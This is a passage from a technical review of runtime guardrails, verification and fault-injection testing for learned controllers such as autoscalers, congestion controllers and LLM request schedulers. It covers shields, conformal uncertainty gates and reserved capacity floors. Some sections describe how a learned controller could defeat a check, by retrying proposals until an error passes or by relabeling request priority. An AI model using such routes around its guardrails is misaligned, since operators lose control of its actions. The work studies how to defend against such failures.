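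The states from which the shield can always keep the system safe resemble the recoverable region, but they do not depend on one particular fallback. A state qualifies if some sequence of actions could prevent a safety violation, so a shield can sometimes leave the learned controller more freedom than a Simplex switch with a crude fallback would.

How much freedom a shield leaves the controller depends on the model of the environment, which has to allow for everything the real environment might do. In the earlier example, the engineers' floor of 34 replicas covered only the current load of 3,000 requests a second. A shield would also have to cover any rise in load before replacements for the removed replicas were running. If load could rise by up to 500 requests a second in that time, the floor would have to be 39, and the autoscaler could remove only one of its 40 replicas. The figure of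 500 would have to come from past traffic. The worst case for an online service is partly a guess, because no physical law limits how many people open an app after a news alert in the way that physics limits how hard a car can brake.

A controller trained with a shield can also come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When the training system replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained on the replacement, the finished controllers produced unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When the system instead penalized the original unrecoverable actions and trained on them, the controllers produced none. The task was small, but the result gives operators a reason to record the actions their guardrails block and use them in retraining, since the model may otherwise never learn that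 those actions were bad.

### When measurements are incomplete

These guarantees assume that the guardrail knows the state of the system. Phan and colleagues state this assumption, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that earlier combinations of shielding and learning ignored the case where the state is only partly observable. In that case, a shield can track every state consistent with its measurements and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. But the number of possible states can grow exponentially, according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), which divides the shield into smaller ones to keep the calculation manageable.

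Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when a guarantee survives both incomplete measurements and any replacement of the learned controller. They begin with a common design that fails. Suppose a statistical test examines each proposal and wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe ones. If the controller tries again after each rejection, the chance that some unsafe proposal passes is

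$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

after $k$ attempts, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This assumes that the test's errors are independent. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, retrying adds no risk, and in the worst case the risk is $k$ times 5%, up to a maximum of 100%. The controller does not have to be malicious, since planning programs often try many candidates and use the first one that passes.

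Their remedy is to have the guardrail work out the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The probability that this set contains an unsafe action then equals the risk from the worst possible controller. A rule such as "at least 39 replicas" already has this form, so a controller cannot get 22 replicas approved by proposing that number a hundred times.

The controller must also have no way around the guardrail. A direct connection to the servers would break this condition, and so would a rule that skips the check when the model's confidence score is high, because a bad model could produce high scores every time.

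Under these conditions, the probability of ever breaking the limits over a series of decisions is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the guardrail considered possible, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that decision $t$ permits something unsafe within that range, and $\eta$ covers flaws in the fallback and in the engineers' safety analysis. Small risks accumulate in the sum. An autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds makes 172,800 decisions in 30 days, so even a one-in-a-million risk per decision adds 17 percentage points to the bound. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the permission check a deterministic calculation, which makes every $\varepsilon_t$ zero and leaves state estimation as the only source of statistical error at run time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting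 error margins around predictions, does not by itself provide the required estimate if engineers calibrated it with one particular controller running.

Better calculation cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the system measures a load of 3,000 requests a second, but a fifth of requests may be missing from the count, so the true figure could be about 3,800. Cutting 40 replicas to 37 would be harmless in one case. In the other it would reduce capacity to 3,700 requests a second and start a growing queue. Wan and colleagues prove that any guardrail in this position satisfies

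$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of permitting the cut when it is harmful, $\beta$ is the chance of blocking it when it is harmless, and $\delta$ says how well the available measurements can distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the operator wants harmless cuts to go through 95% of the time, the guardrail will permit at least 75% of the harmful ones.

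Engineers can design the guardrail so that it does not have to decide between the two cases at run time. They may be able to show in advance that the dangerous case cannot occur. If they cannot, the guardrail can permit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as keeping all 40 replicas, or hand control to the fallback when no such action exists. Kubernetes takes a similar precaution when one of its metrics is missing. The fallback needs its own justification, because one that calculates the number of replicas from the same faulty load figure could also choose too few.

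The bound does not depend on how good the learned controller is, so operators who retrain often need not repeat the safety analysis. A bad controller changes how often the guardrail steps in, which the theory does not limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe how much this mattered for a system that automatically pulls F-16s out of dives. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery was possible. One pilot thought a single unnecessary maneuver would probably make pilots turn the system off.

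### Single requests and percentiles

The limits discussed so far apply to a state or a single action. A service-level objective usually applies to a proportion of many requests, which a guardrail controls much less directly. Tsai (2026) bases a guardrail on this distinction in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*.

Suppose a service promises to admit a customer's first six requests in each second. A guardrail can apply this rule to each request as it arrives by counting requests, and rejecting any of the first six is an identifiable violation. Tsai's 95th-percentile target, by contrast, describes the distribution of response times over all possible arrivals and processing times, so no single slow response violates it.

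A target over a fixed period is a partial exception. If the target allows 3,000 failures in four weeks, the 3,001st breaks it, and a monitor can detect that by counting. But no action can then repair the total, and refusing the request doesn't help because a refusal also counts as a failure. The guardrail can only act earlier, on an estimate of where the total is heading, and such estimates are noisy. If the true rate of slow requests is 1%, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain 4 to 16 slow ones, so a service that is exactly on target may appear to be well above or below it.

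### A reserved floor, tested on two GPUs

Tsai studies a server that runs a large language model for several customers. A learned component predicts latency and decides which requests to admit. If it admits too many, protected requests, which come from customers who paid for a guarantee, may wait behind everyone else's. The guardrail reserves a fixed number of admissions in each one-second window for protected requests and always starts a waiting protected request before any other. The learned component controls only the remaining admissions. Because the reservation is always in force, the guardrail has no detection delay and no fallback policy to switch to.

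The guardrail can also drop a request, but only if the request would be late even by an optimistic estimate of its processing time. Because the estimate is optimistic, the system never drops a request it could have answered in time, but it still processes some that turn out to be late. An overestimate would avoid processing late requests but drop some that could have been answered in time. This rule almost never applied in the tests.

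Admission alone does not make an answer timely. A server that admits everyone keeps the admission promise perfectly, yet in Tsai's tests such a server answered only 8–13% of the guaranteed requests on time. The promise about response time needs further assumptions:

- No request takes longer to process than a known maximum, $s_{\max}$.
- The reserved requests fit within the server's capacity.
- Protected requests left over from one window do not pile up in the next.
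- The system establishes which customer sent a request before the model handles it, and the guardrail's windows start at the same moments as those in the contract.

Given these, and with $B$ reserved requests per window and $C$ requests running at once, a protected request takes at most

$$s_{\max}\left(1 + \left\lceil \frac{B}{C} \right\rceil\right).$$

It may first have to wait for a running request to finish, since the server does not interrupt work in progress. The protected requests then run in groups of $C$.

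Tsai tested the guardrail on two Nvidia V100 GPUs running a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, four requests at a time. Tsai gave the learned latency predictor four different degrees of error and did ten runs with each. With the guardrail, none of the 2,880 protected requests missed a deadline of 1,820 ms, compared with 86% to 94% without it. The order of service was essential. In a separate overload test that admitted exactly the same requests, serving them first come, first served made 71% of the protected ones late. Protecting some requests delayed those of other customers, and in a related run about 98% of the unprotected requests missed their deadlines.

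Zero misses is a strong result, but the formula does not predict it. With a maximum processing time of 660 ms and six reserved requests, the formula gives 660 × 3 = 1,980 ms, which is longer than the deadline. It guarantees success only with four reserved requests and a deadline of at least 1,320 ms. The larger reservation worked because requests rarely arrived in the worst possible pattern. The 660 ms maximum is an estimate from measurements, although no protected request in the main runs exceeded 601 ms. Since requests in the same run affect one another, Tsai treats each run as one observation. Ten successful runs at one setting are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% of runs.

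The protection failed when the reserved load exceeded the server's capacity, because a reservation only changes the order in which the server handles requests. With eight reserved requests per second, the load was 1.19 times capacity, and 69% of protected requests missed their deadlines. At 1.04 times capacity, the queue grew too slowly for any protected requests to be late before the test ended. Tsai found the same kind of failure on a second pair of GPUs.

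When Tsai replayed real, bursty traffic, the guardrail rejected a third of the protected requests because they exceeded the reservation. Every protected request it admitted met its deadline, whereas admitting everything would have made about 90% late. The guardrail rejected only requests beyond the promised number, provided that its one-second windows started at the same moment as the contract's. If the windows were out of step, as few as 67% of the guaranteed requests were admitted and on time.

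Counting requests also fails when some are much larger than others. In a test with a mix of short and long answers, 62% of the protected requests that the guardrail admitted were answered late. Weighting each request by its expected length eliminated the late answers, but only by rejecting 38% of protected requests.

Simpler rules did as well as the guardrail in some tests. A fixed cap for each class of customer matched it when requests were of similar size, but with a single cap for everyone, unprotected traffic crowded out protected requests and made 75% of them late. The serving software's own priority setting also protected every request at a deadline of 1,284 ms, but 46% missed a deadline of 900 ms. The benefit therefore seems to come from reserving capacity per customer, an old scheduling technique, and operators may not need new software to get it.

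The guarantee also depends on the model being unable to change customer labels. Tsai ran a separate test of the Gateway API Inference Extension, Kubernetes software that routes requests to AI models, with simulated servers behind it. Five protected requests met their deadlines when labeled correctly, but all five missed them after a deliberate fault gave them a low-priority label. Wan and colleagues' no-bypass condition applies here because a model that can relabel a request can get around a rule that depends on the label.

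This guarantee does not cover learned autoscalers, because Tsai excludes models that can change the server's capacity, which is what an autoscaler does. In a preliminary test in which throughput fell by 62%, only 3 of 120 protected requests were on time when the reservation was left unchanged. Lowering the reservation made every admitted request punctual, but the server then rejected 83% of the protected requests. An autoscaler needs a floor on replicas first, because a reservation for particular customers only works if there is enough capacity to honor it.

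For the percentile target, Tsai offers only a simulator's forecast, made before deployment, of whether a configuration will meet it. Across 1,320 measured combinations of configuration and deadline, 96.9% of the simulator's approvals were correct, but only 16.7% were correct in disputed cases near full capacity, where an operator would most want an answer. Giving the simulator a pessimistic processing time removed all the wrong approvals but made it reject more configurations that would have worked. In another set of tests below full capacity, the same correction removed every error at first, but only 90% of approvals were correct when Tsai calibrated it on a tenth of the runs and tested it on the rest.

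### Proving properties before deployment

Guardrails leave the model unchanged. Verification examines the model itself before deployment and tries to prove that it meets a requirement for every input in some range. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, applied verification to three learned controllers: Aurora, which controls network congestion; Pensieve, which chooses video quality; and DeepRM, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster.

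An engineer writes down a requirement, for example that Aurora lowers its sending rate when network conditions are poor, and describes how one state of the system can lead to the next. The tool then searches for a sequence of states that violates the requirement, and either returns one as a counterexample or proves that none exists. Eliyahu and colleagues proved some natural requirements for these systems and found situations in which the models violated other basic ones. Ordinary testing might have missed those situations, and a guardrail would have encountered them only with customers' traffic.

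The method is limited in scale. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up on the same three controllers, explains that verification was practical because the controllers' neural networks are of moderate size. It also distinguishes checking sequences up to a fixed length from proving a property for sequences of any length. The researchers used k-induction, the main technique for the latter, on Aurora and Pensieve but not on DeepRM.

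A yes-or-no verdict also does little to help fix a model that fails. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier verification in *C3* and build the check into training. Their method, which a later version of the paper calls Canopy, uses abstract interpretation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the possible outputs. If a delay measurement might be off by a few milliseconds, for example, the calculation covers every value within that margin of error. Training then rewards controllers that behave well even in the worst case within the range. In their tests, congestion controllers trained this way were adaptable and had better worst-case reliability than other learned controllers across a range of network conditions.

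All these proofs rest on assumptions that a running service can break. The engineer must have specified the right requirement and an input range that covers what the model will receive, and the description of the environment must be accurate. Each proof also applies to only one trained network, so it doesn't carry over after retraining. A proof that an autoscaler always proposes at least one replica per 90 measured requests would remain valid if the measurements missed a fifth of the traffic, but the service would run out of capacity.

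This is why people who work on verification also want monitors. Saxena, for instance, worked on C3 and is also first author on the 2025 guardrail proposal. Hobbs and colleagues go further, arguing that learned controllers are often too complex and change too much for rigorous proofs, which makes an outside guardrail more practical. But they add that a guardrail should not replace having some confidence in the controller.

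A guardrail also handles some requirements badly. "Every waiting task eventually runs" is hard to enforce by correcting individual scheduling decisions, because each decision can look reasonable while one task waits indefinitely. Checks take time as well, which matters for a model as fast as the one in LinnOS. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines verification of a trained controller with a shield at run time. If verification has shown that a model behaves safely for a range of inputs, engineers could skip the slow check there, although the system would still have to confirm on every decision that the input lies in that range.

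## Experiments that break the controller on purpose

A proof about a guarded controller holds only while its assumptions do. Fault injection, or deliberately breaking part of a system to test it, shows what happens when something goes wrong. To test a guardrail, engineers can inject the same fault twice, once with the guardrail on and once with it off, and compare the damage.

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually full set of these comparisons. SOL is a framework for building learned controllers that run on individual cloud servers. The researchers, from Stanford, Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, first counted 77 management programs on servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. None of the programs learned on the server itself at the time, but the researchers thought 27 could benefit from doing so.

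This kind of controller trains while customers' programs are running, so engineers cannot test the finished model in advance. It also runs at low priority, so its predictions can be late as well as wrong. Azure might allow such a program 1% of the processor's time, and less when customers are busy.

### Two loops with separate checks

SOL splits each controller into two loops that run independently. The model loop collects measurements, updates the model and puts predictions in a queue. The action loop uses predictions from the queue to decide what to change on the server, such as the processor's speed. Because the action loop does little computation, it can usually keep running when the model loop gets too little processor time. If no prediction arrives within a set time, the action loop takes a safe action.

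In the model loop, SOL validates every measurement and discards those that fail, so the model does not learn from them. It also checks the model's accuracy at regular intervals. A model that fails this check keeps learning and predicting, but SOL sends the action loop default predictions from a cautious rule instead. SOL resumes using the model's predictions once their accuracy recovers, rather than after a fixed wait. Every prediction, including the default ones, has an expiry time, because a correct forecast of the next 25 milliseconds is useless a second later.

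The action loop has an end-to-end check that measures the effect on customers or the server without relying on the model. If this check fails, SOL takes a corrective action and pauses the loop until the problem is gone. SOL also has a cleanup function that stops the controller and restores the server's normal settings. It must work even when the controller has crashed, and an engineer can run it without knowing how the controller works.

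### Three controllers

SmartOverclock, one of three controllers the researchers built with SOL, decides when to run processors faster than their normal speed. This helps programs that compute a lot, but it wastes power on a program that is waiting for a disk. Every second, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses 1.5 GHz (the normal speed), 1.9 GHz or 2.3 GHz. One time in ten it chooses at random, to keep learning. The cloud provider cannot see how quickly a customer's program answers requests, so the algorithm counts a higher speed as worthwhile if the processor completes more instructions per second. On a workload that alternated between bursts and idleness, running at 2.3 GHz all the time was 13% faster than SmartOverclock but used twice the power.

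SmartHarvest lends customers' idle processor cores to low-priority jobs. *SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) described the system, and the SOL team later rebuilt it with more checks. Yawen Wang, the first author of both papers, combined the two projects in a dissertation, *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (2022). Its model predicts the largest number of cores that customers will need in the next 25 ms. Lending too many cores does more harm than lending too few, so training adds a fixed penalty whenever the model underestimates that number.

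The 2021 version already had two guardrails. If customers use every core left to them, the system immediately raises their share to one more than their peak over the past second, up to the number they paid for. The other guardrail measures how long customers' work waits for a core. Normally the p99 wait is below 6 microseconds. If at least 1% of waits exceed 50 microseconds in two successive half-second periods, the system returns all the cores and stops lending for ten seconds.

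Wang and colleagues tested SmartHarvest on a customer machine with ten cores. It lent 1.5 to 3.5 cores on average and raised p99 latency by no more than 10%. Keeping a fixed number of cores idle was less adaptable because the search index behind Microsoft's Bing needed only four, while Memcached, a fast data store, needed seven.

Recovery is much easier here than for an autoscaler, because a borrowed core comes back within about 10 ms, while a new server can take minutes to start. The ten-second pause is less reassuring, because if the customer's load stayed unpredictable, the system could in the worst case cause one bad second in every eleven. That is about 9% of the time, which is enough to determine the p99.

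The third controller, SmartMemory, moves rarely used data from a server's fast memory to cheaper, slower memory. It scans memory to find this data, but frequent scanning slows programs down. Its model learns how often to scan each 2 MB region, from every 300 ms to every 9.6 seconds. SmartMemory's SLO is that at least 80% of memory accesses go to fast memory.

### What the faults did

The table shows the faults for which the researchers gave figures. The first three concern SmartOverclock and the last two SmartHarvest.

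| Injected fault | Without the guardrail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of speed readings are impossible values | Performance 17% lower | No loss |
| The model always chooses the highest speed | Power up 268% | Power up 18% |
| The model stalls for 30 seconds | Power up 36% | Power up 3% |
| The model learns from periods when customers had no spare cores | p99 up to 40% higher | p99 well under 10% higher |
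| The model stalls for 1 second | p99 up to 30% higher | Increase up to three times smaller |

A few bad readings did so much damage because the model learned from them. A wrong reading in a fixed rule such as the Kubernetes formula affects only the decisions that use it, but in a learning controller it also changes later decisions. A simple check prevented this by rejecting any reading below zero or above the most instructions the processor could complete. All the injected readings were outside that range, so the check was almost certain to work in the experiment, but it would have accepted a plausible number from a faulty counter.

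A controller may receive false but plausible data. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests on physical servers whose management software detects faults and recommends repairs. A fabricated alert passed through the software unchecked because nothing verified that the reading behind it was genuine.

The 268% increase in power came from a program that spends its time waiting for a disk. The accuracy check detected that higher speeds brought no benefit and replaced the model's choices with the normal speed. The remaining 18% increase probably comes from the delay before detection and from the random trials, which continue while the normal speed is in force. The same broken model did well on a busy data store because the highest speed happened to be the right choice there, so an engineer who tested only that program would have concluded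 that the fault was harmless.

The researchers timed the 30-second stall to begin just as a batch of work finished, leaving an idle processor at high speed. A version of the controller that waited for the model kept the processor at high speed for the full 30 seconds. SOL's action loop stopped waiting after five seconds and restored the normal speed. For SmartHarvest, the limit is 100 ms because a shortage of cores immediately slows customers' workloads.

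In the fourth row of the table, the data was accurate but misleading. If customers have six cores and use all six, the data doesn't show whether they needed six or nine. A model that records their demand as six will lend out too many cores, so customers will use all their cores more often. Discarding data from these periods kept the increase in p99 well under 10%. But the 2021 version of SmartHarvest also discarded this data, so the result shows the value of an existing guardrail, not one that SOL introduced.

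Wang and colleagues also made SmartHarvest's model consistently underestimate what customers needed. The accuracy check that SOL added reduced the effect on latency by up to a factor of four, but SmartHarvest then lent fewer cores.

### Why one layer was not enough

The SmartMemory experiment used a workload designed to be hard to learn, a program that repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80. The controller met its SLO 66% of the time without guardrails and 90% of the time with all the guardrails on.

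When more than 20% of accesses go to slow memory, the end-to-end check moves the 100 most heavily used regions back to fast memory. This worked well for isolated mistakes. When the program's behavior changed at about 250 and 500 seconds, the check restored service at once, before the model's next prediction.

Starting at about 800 seconds, though, the model was wrong for several rounds in a row, and the end-to-end check on its own took minutes to restore service. It could act only after the harm appeared, and each correction moved at most 200 MB. It also left the cause in place, so the model could send heavily used data back to slow memory once the action loop resumed.

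The accuracy check dealt with the cause by scanning a random 10% of regions at the highest frequency and comparing the result with what the model's schedule would have found. If the schedule missed more than a quarter of accesses, SOL switched to a default that moved only the least-used 5% of regions to slow memory. In the run with both checks, this avoided the long violation.

Checking the model's accuracy could not replace the end-to-end check either, because a model can correctly identify the data a program has been using and the system can still miss the SLO when the program switches to different data. Even scanning all memory at the highest frequency, without a model, did not prevent violations after such changes.

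### What the SOL experiments leave open

All the experiments ran on a single server because, the researchers reasoned, controllers on different servers operate independently. That reasoning is sound for a fault that affects one machine. But a faulty software update could break the same controller on thousands of servers at once, and the extra power they draw might then exceed what the building can supply. The update could also slow many of the servers behind the same web page at the same time.

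The people who designed the guardrails also chose the faults, and most faults matched a particular guardrail. The results are therefore good evidence that each guardrail works as intended, but weak evidence about how they handle faults nobody planned for. They also do not show how often the guardrails would override a model that was working properly.

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of faults can matter. It compares two ways of inserting bugs into OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds. At the same places in the code, bugs written by language models caused more crashes, while bugs from a fixed catalogue caused more silent failures, in which an operation appears to succeed but leaves the system in an inconsistent state. OpenStack is not a learned controller, but tests of learned controllers have the same problem. A monitor that looks for crashes would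 seem more effective if tested with the language-model bugs than with the catalogue bugs.

SOL's measurements are also indirect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that instructions per second is an imperfect guide to whether a customer benefits from a faster processor. A program that repeatedly checks whether some data has arrived completes many instructions without doing useful work. SmartOverclock might speed it up for no benefit, and the end-to-end check might not detect this, because it measures how busy the processor is. Two checks give less protection than they seem to when the same misleading behavior can cause both to fail. The evidence for SmartHarvest is better, since the researchers measured the p99 latency of two real programs and found that the guardrails protected it.

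Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties its checks to individual controllers. This matters because a property such as fair access to the processor, or the total time a program waits for memory, can depend on several controllers at once. SmartHarvest could take cores from a customer while SmartMemory moves the same customer's data to slow memory, with each controller staying within its own limits. The SOL experiments tested the controllers separately, so they provide no evidence about such combined effects.

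They also objected to the work SOL leaves to developers, but it requires little extra code. SmartHarvest went from 1,900 lines to 1,990 in SOL, with the full set of checks. Deciding what to measure and where to set the limits is harder, and the SOL team did this mostly by experiment. A common language for guardrails would make the checks easier to write and share, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

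### Later tests of learned controllers

More recent studies often use a program to search for damaging conditions. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against congestion controllers. The adversary could raise or lower one measurement, the shortest packet round-trip time, by up to 50%. The table shows how much less of the available bandwidth each controller then used.

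| Controller | Type | Loss of bandwidth use |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 3% |
| Orca | Learned | 8% |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 10% |
| BBR | Hand-written | 15% |

The learned controllers also lost less when the adversary varied the network's bandwidth instead of the measurement. These results are evidence against assuming that a simple fallback policy will handle bad data better than the model it replaces, but they do not show that learned controllers are robust in general. BBR calculates its sending rate from two estimates, and the adversary was corrupting one of them. Orca leaves rapid adjustments to a classic algorithm, which may account for part of its robustness. Bandwidth use is also an average, so it is a poor measure of how the slowest requests fared.

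The way an experimenter injects a fault can matter as much as the fault. Before testing three learned controllers, Khilji and colleagues registered nine predictions, each that a controller would do worse than a simple policy under late measurements, an altered workload or corrupted inputs. Seven of the predictions were wrong, but the researchers do not conclude that the controllers were robust, because several results depended on details of the test.

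One of the three was DeepRM, the job scheduler mentioned earlier. When measurements were late, the simple policy often chose a job that it could no longer start, and in 68.6% of the affected steps the simulator made it do nothing for this reason. When the researchers let the simple policy start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's advantage fell by 63%. Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs, beat a fixed division of the servers in all 30 runs at the main delay setting, but lost in 24 of 30 at a quarter of that setting. A learned autoscaler beat a rule under delay while it kept learning, but lost to the same rule when the researchers froze its model.

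They also found that a changed decision does not necessarily cause harm. Small changes to DeepRM's inputs altered its preferred action in about 70% of states, yet DeepRM still did better overall than the simple policy. A guardrail that counted changed decisions would have raised constant alarms.

### Searching for failures and writing rules against them

Conditions so bad that every controller fails say little about any one of them. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, therefore searched for failures that another policy would have avoided. Their system, ReGuard, looks for the sequence of network conditions $e$ with the largest regret,

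$$R(e) = J(\pi^*_e; e) - J(\pi; e),$$

where $J$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\pi^*_e$ is the best policy for those conditions. Since nobody can calculate the best policy exactly, ReGuard usually runs several well-known hand-written policies and uses whichever does best.

The search found conditions in which three learned controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. One was a fast connection that occasionally dropped packets, where Sage, a learned congestion controller, slowed down sharply after each loss and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. In another, a load balancer called Park sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle.

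ReGuard then compares the failing controller with the policy that succeeded and turns the differences into simple rules. A rule for Park applies when an incoming job is small, a slow server has a backlog and a fast server is lightly loaded. Other rules then reopen the fast servers that have room. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step. When no rule applies, the controller's decision stands.

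The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the performance gap. The rules also helped in difficult conditions found by other search methods. They slightly improved performance on ordinary traffic, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult conditions often made it worse. With the rules, Sage's decisions took up to 50% of its 10 ms time limit, compared with 41% before.

This method is less likely than SOL's hand-picked faults to test only what the guardrail's designers had in mind, but it still cannot show that the worst case has been found. The researchers prove that the regret they find is within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the true maximum, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall of the search and $\delta$ is the shortfall of the reference policy. In practice, neither number is known. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, Sage's average gap fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. That figure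 covers only failures that the same search could find, under network conditions its designers allowed, and in which BBR or one of two other standard controllers did better than Sage.

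## Experiments with unfamiliar workloads

An uncertainty gate is meant to help even in conditions that a search such as ReGuard's has not covered. It estimates how unreliable each prediction is, and when the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the prediction and uses the fallback policy. The gate can reject a prediction before the system acts on it, whereas a latency monitor reacts only after service has become worse. But the gate has to rely on indirect signs, because nobody knows yet whether the prediction is right.

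### Three warning signs in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar compared three such signs in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They presented the work at a networking workshop in November 2020 as *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*. Their learned controller, Pensieve, and the fallback policy each choose one of six quality levels for every four-second chunk of video. The fallback policy is a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded. The score rewards high quality and penalizes pauses and changes in quality.

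The first of three signs was unfamiliar measurements. A small detector learned the boundary of the training data from the average and spread of recent network speeds, and the system switched to the simple rule after three consecutive readings outside it. The second sign was disagreement between the actions chosen by five copies of Pensieve, which were trained on the same data from different random starting points. The third was disagreement between the predictions of five networks that estimated how well the rest of the video would play under a single copy of Pensieve.

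The researchers used six sets of network traces, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated by computer. They trained on each set and tested on all six, which gave six combinations where the training and test sets matched and 30 where they differed. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the thresholds so that all three gates scored the same on the matched combinations.

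On familiar networks, Pensieve beat the simple rule in all six tests. The gated versions scored between the two, because the gates sometimes switched Pensieve off when it was working well. On unfamiliar networks, Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing quality levels at random. All three gates raised its average, median and worst scores on unfamiliar networks, but by very different amounts.

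The detector for unfamiliar measurements had the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement about outcomes produced the best single result, probably because it let Pensieve continue on some unfamiliar networks where it still did well. Disagreement about actions worked badly and averaged a lower score than random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that copies of Pensieve learn different but equally good strategies, so they disagree even on familiar networks. To match the other gates on familiar networks, this gate needed a high threshold, which let through too many bad decisions on unfamiliar ones.

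The signal that worked best for avoiding bad results also took the least computing time. Its detector took less than eight seconds to train and 0.5 ms per decision. Each extra copy of Pensieve took about eight hours to train, and comparing the copies took 3 ms per decision.

These tests are weak evidence of how quickly a gate would respond to a change, because the network was unfamiliar from the first chunk. For the computer-generated networks, the detector examined 30 steps at a time, or about two minutes of a 16-minute video. A detector with a window that long might respond late if a familiar network changed halfway through the video.

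### Three estimates of uncertainty

Pensieve has seconds to make each decision. In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (2026), Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues at MIT and Google tested gates on three tasks with time limits from minutes to microseconds, and compared three ways to estimate uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each of its internal weights, with probabilities attached, instead of the single fixed number used in an ordinary network. The system draws a set of values at random, makes a prediction and repeats this many times. If three runs predict 48, 50 and 52, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 2. If they predict 20, 50 and 80, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 30, so the prediction is much less reliable. A faster variant calculates the mean and the spread in a single pass but needs more memory.

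The method that needs the least computation measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data. Gohil and colleagues flagged any input farther from that average than 90% of the training examples, so the threshold flags a tenth of the training data by design. The method also works poorly if the data forms separate clusters. If a model trained only on loads near 50 and near 150 users, an input of 100 users would lie near the average and count as familiar.

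Conformal prediction works with any model. To find its margin of error, an engineer sets aside a calibration set, a group of examples that the model did not train on, and records how wrong the model is on each. Suppose nine latency predictions are wrong by 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 ms. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) gives the standard rule, which for 90% coverage picks the error at position

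$$0.9 \times (n+1) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

in the sorted list, or 12 ms. If the model next predicts 180 ms, the interval runs from 168 to 192 ms. The rule works because a tenth error of the same kind as the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

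In this basic form, every interval has the same width, so a gate could not use the width to separate good predictions from bad ones. Gohil and colleagues therefore weight each calibration error by $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the distance between that calibration example and the new input, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The width then depends mainly on the model's errors on similar inputs, and the gate rejects a prediction if its interval is too wide.

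### What the 90% guarantee requires

Gohil and colleagues describe conformal prediction as guaranteeing coverage for any model or data distribution. The standard guarantee holds for any distribution only if the calibration and live data are exchangeable. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that the distribution of exchangeable examples does not depend on their order. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out that such examples must all have the same distribution. Distribution shift breaks this condition, so the guarantee does not hold in the situation the gate is meant to handle.

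If a software update doubles every error in the example above, the nine errors become 4, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 18 and 24 ms, and a margin of 12 ms covers only six of them. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) makes the general point that errors may grow after a shift and the intervals then cover too little.

It is possible to limit the loss mathematically. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) derived a bound, which *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives as

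$$P(\text{covered}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage and $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight of calibration example $i$. The last term measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the probability distribution of the whole dataset changes when that example swaps places with the new one. If the change is 0.2 for every example and the weights are equal, a 90% guarantee falls to about 70%. Above about 0.9, the guarantee falls to zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving recent examples more weight to reduce this loss, but just after a change there are no recent examples of the new conditions.

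The bound also requires the engineer to fix the weights in advance, whereas those of Gohil and colleagues depend on the new input. Their weighted percentile also stays the same if 100 is added to every distance, because this multiplies all the weights by the same factor. An input far from every calibration example can therefore get as narrow an interval as one close to them. Unlike the algorithm that Gohil and colleagues published, the formula in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* reserves part of the total weight for the new input, so the interval would become infinitely wide if all the calibration examples had almost no weight.

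Another approach adjusts the threshold as errors appear. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this approach to decide when to switch to a safe controller. The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time, so a burst of errors can still occur immediately after a change.

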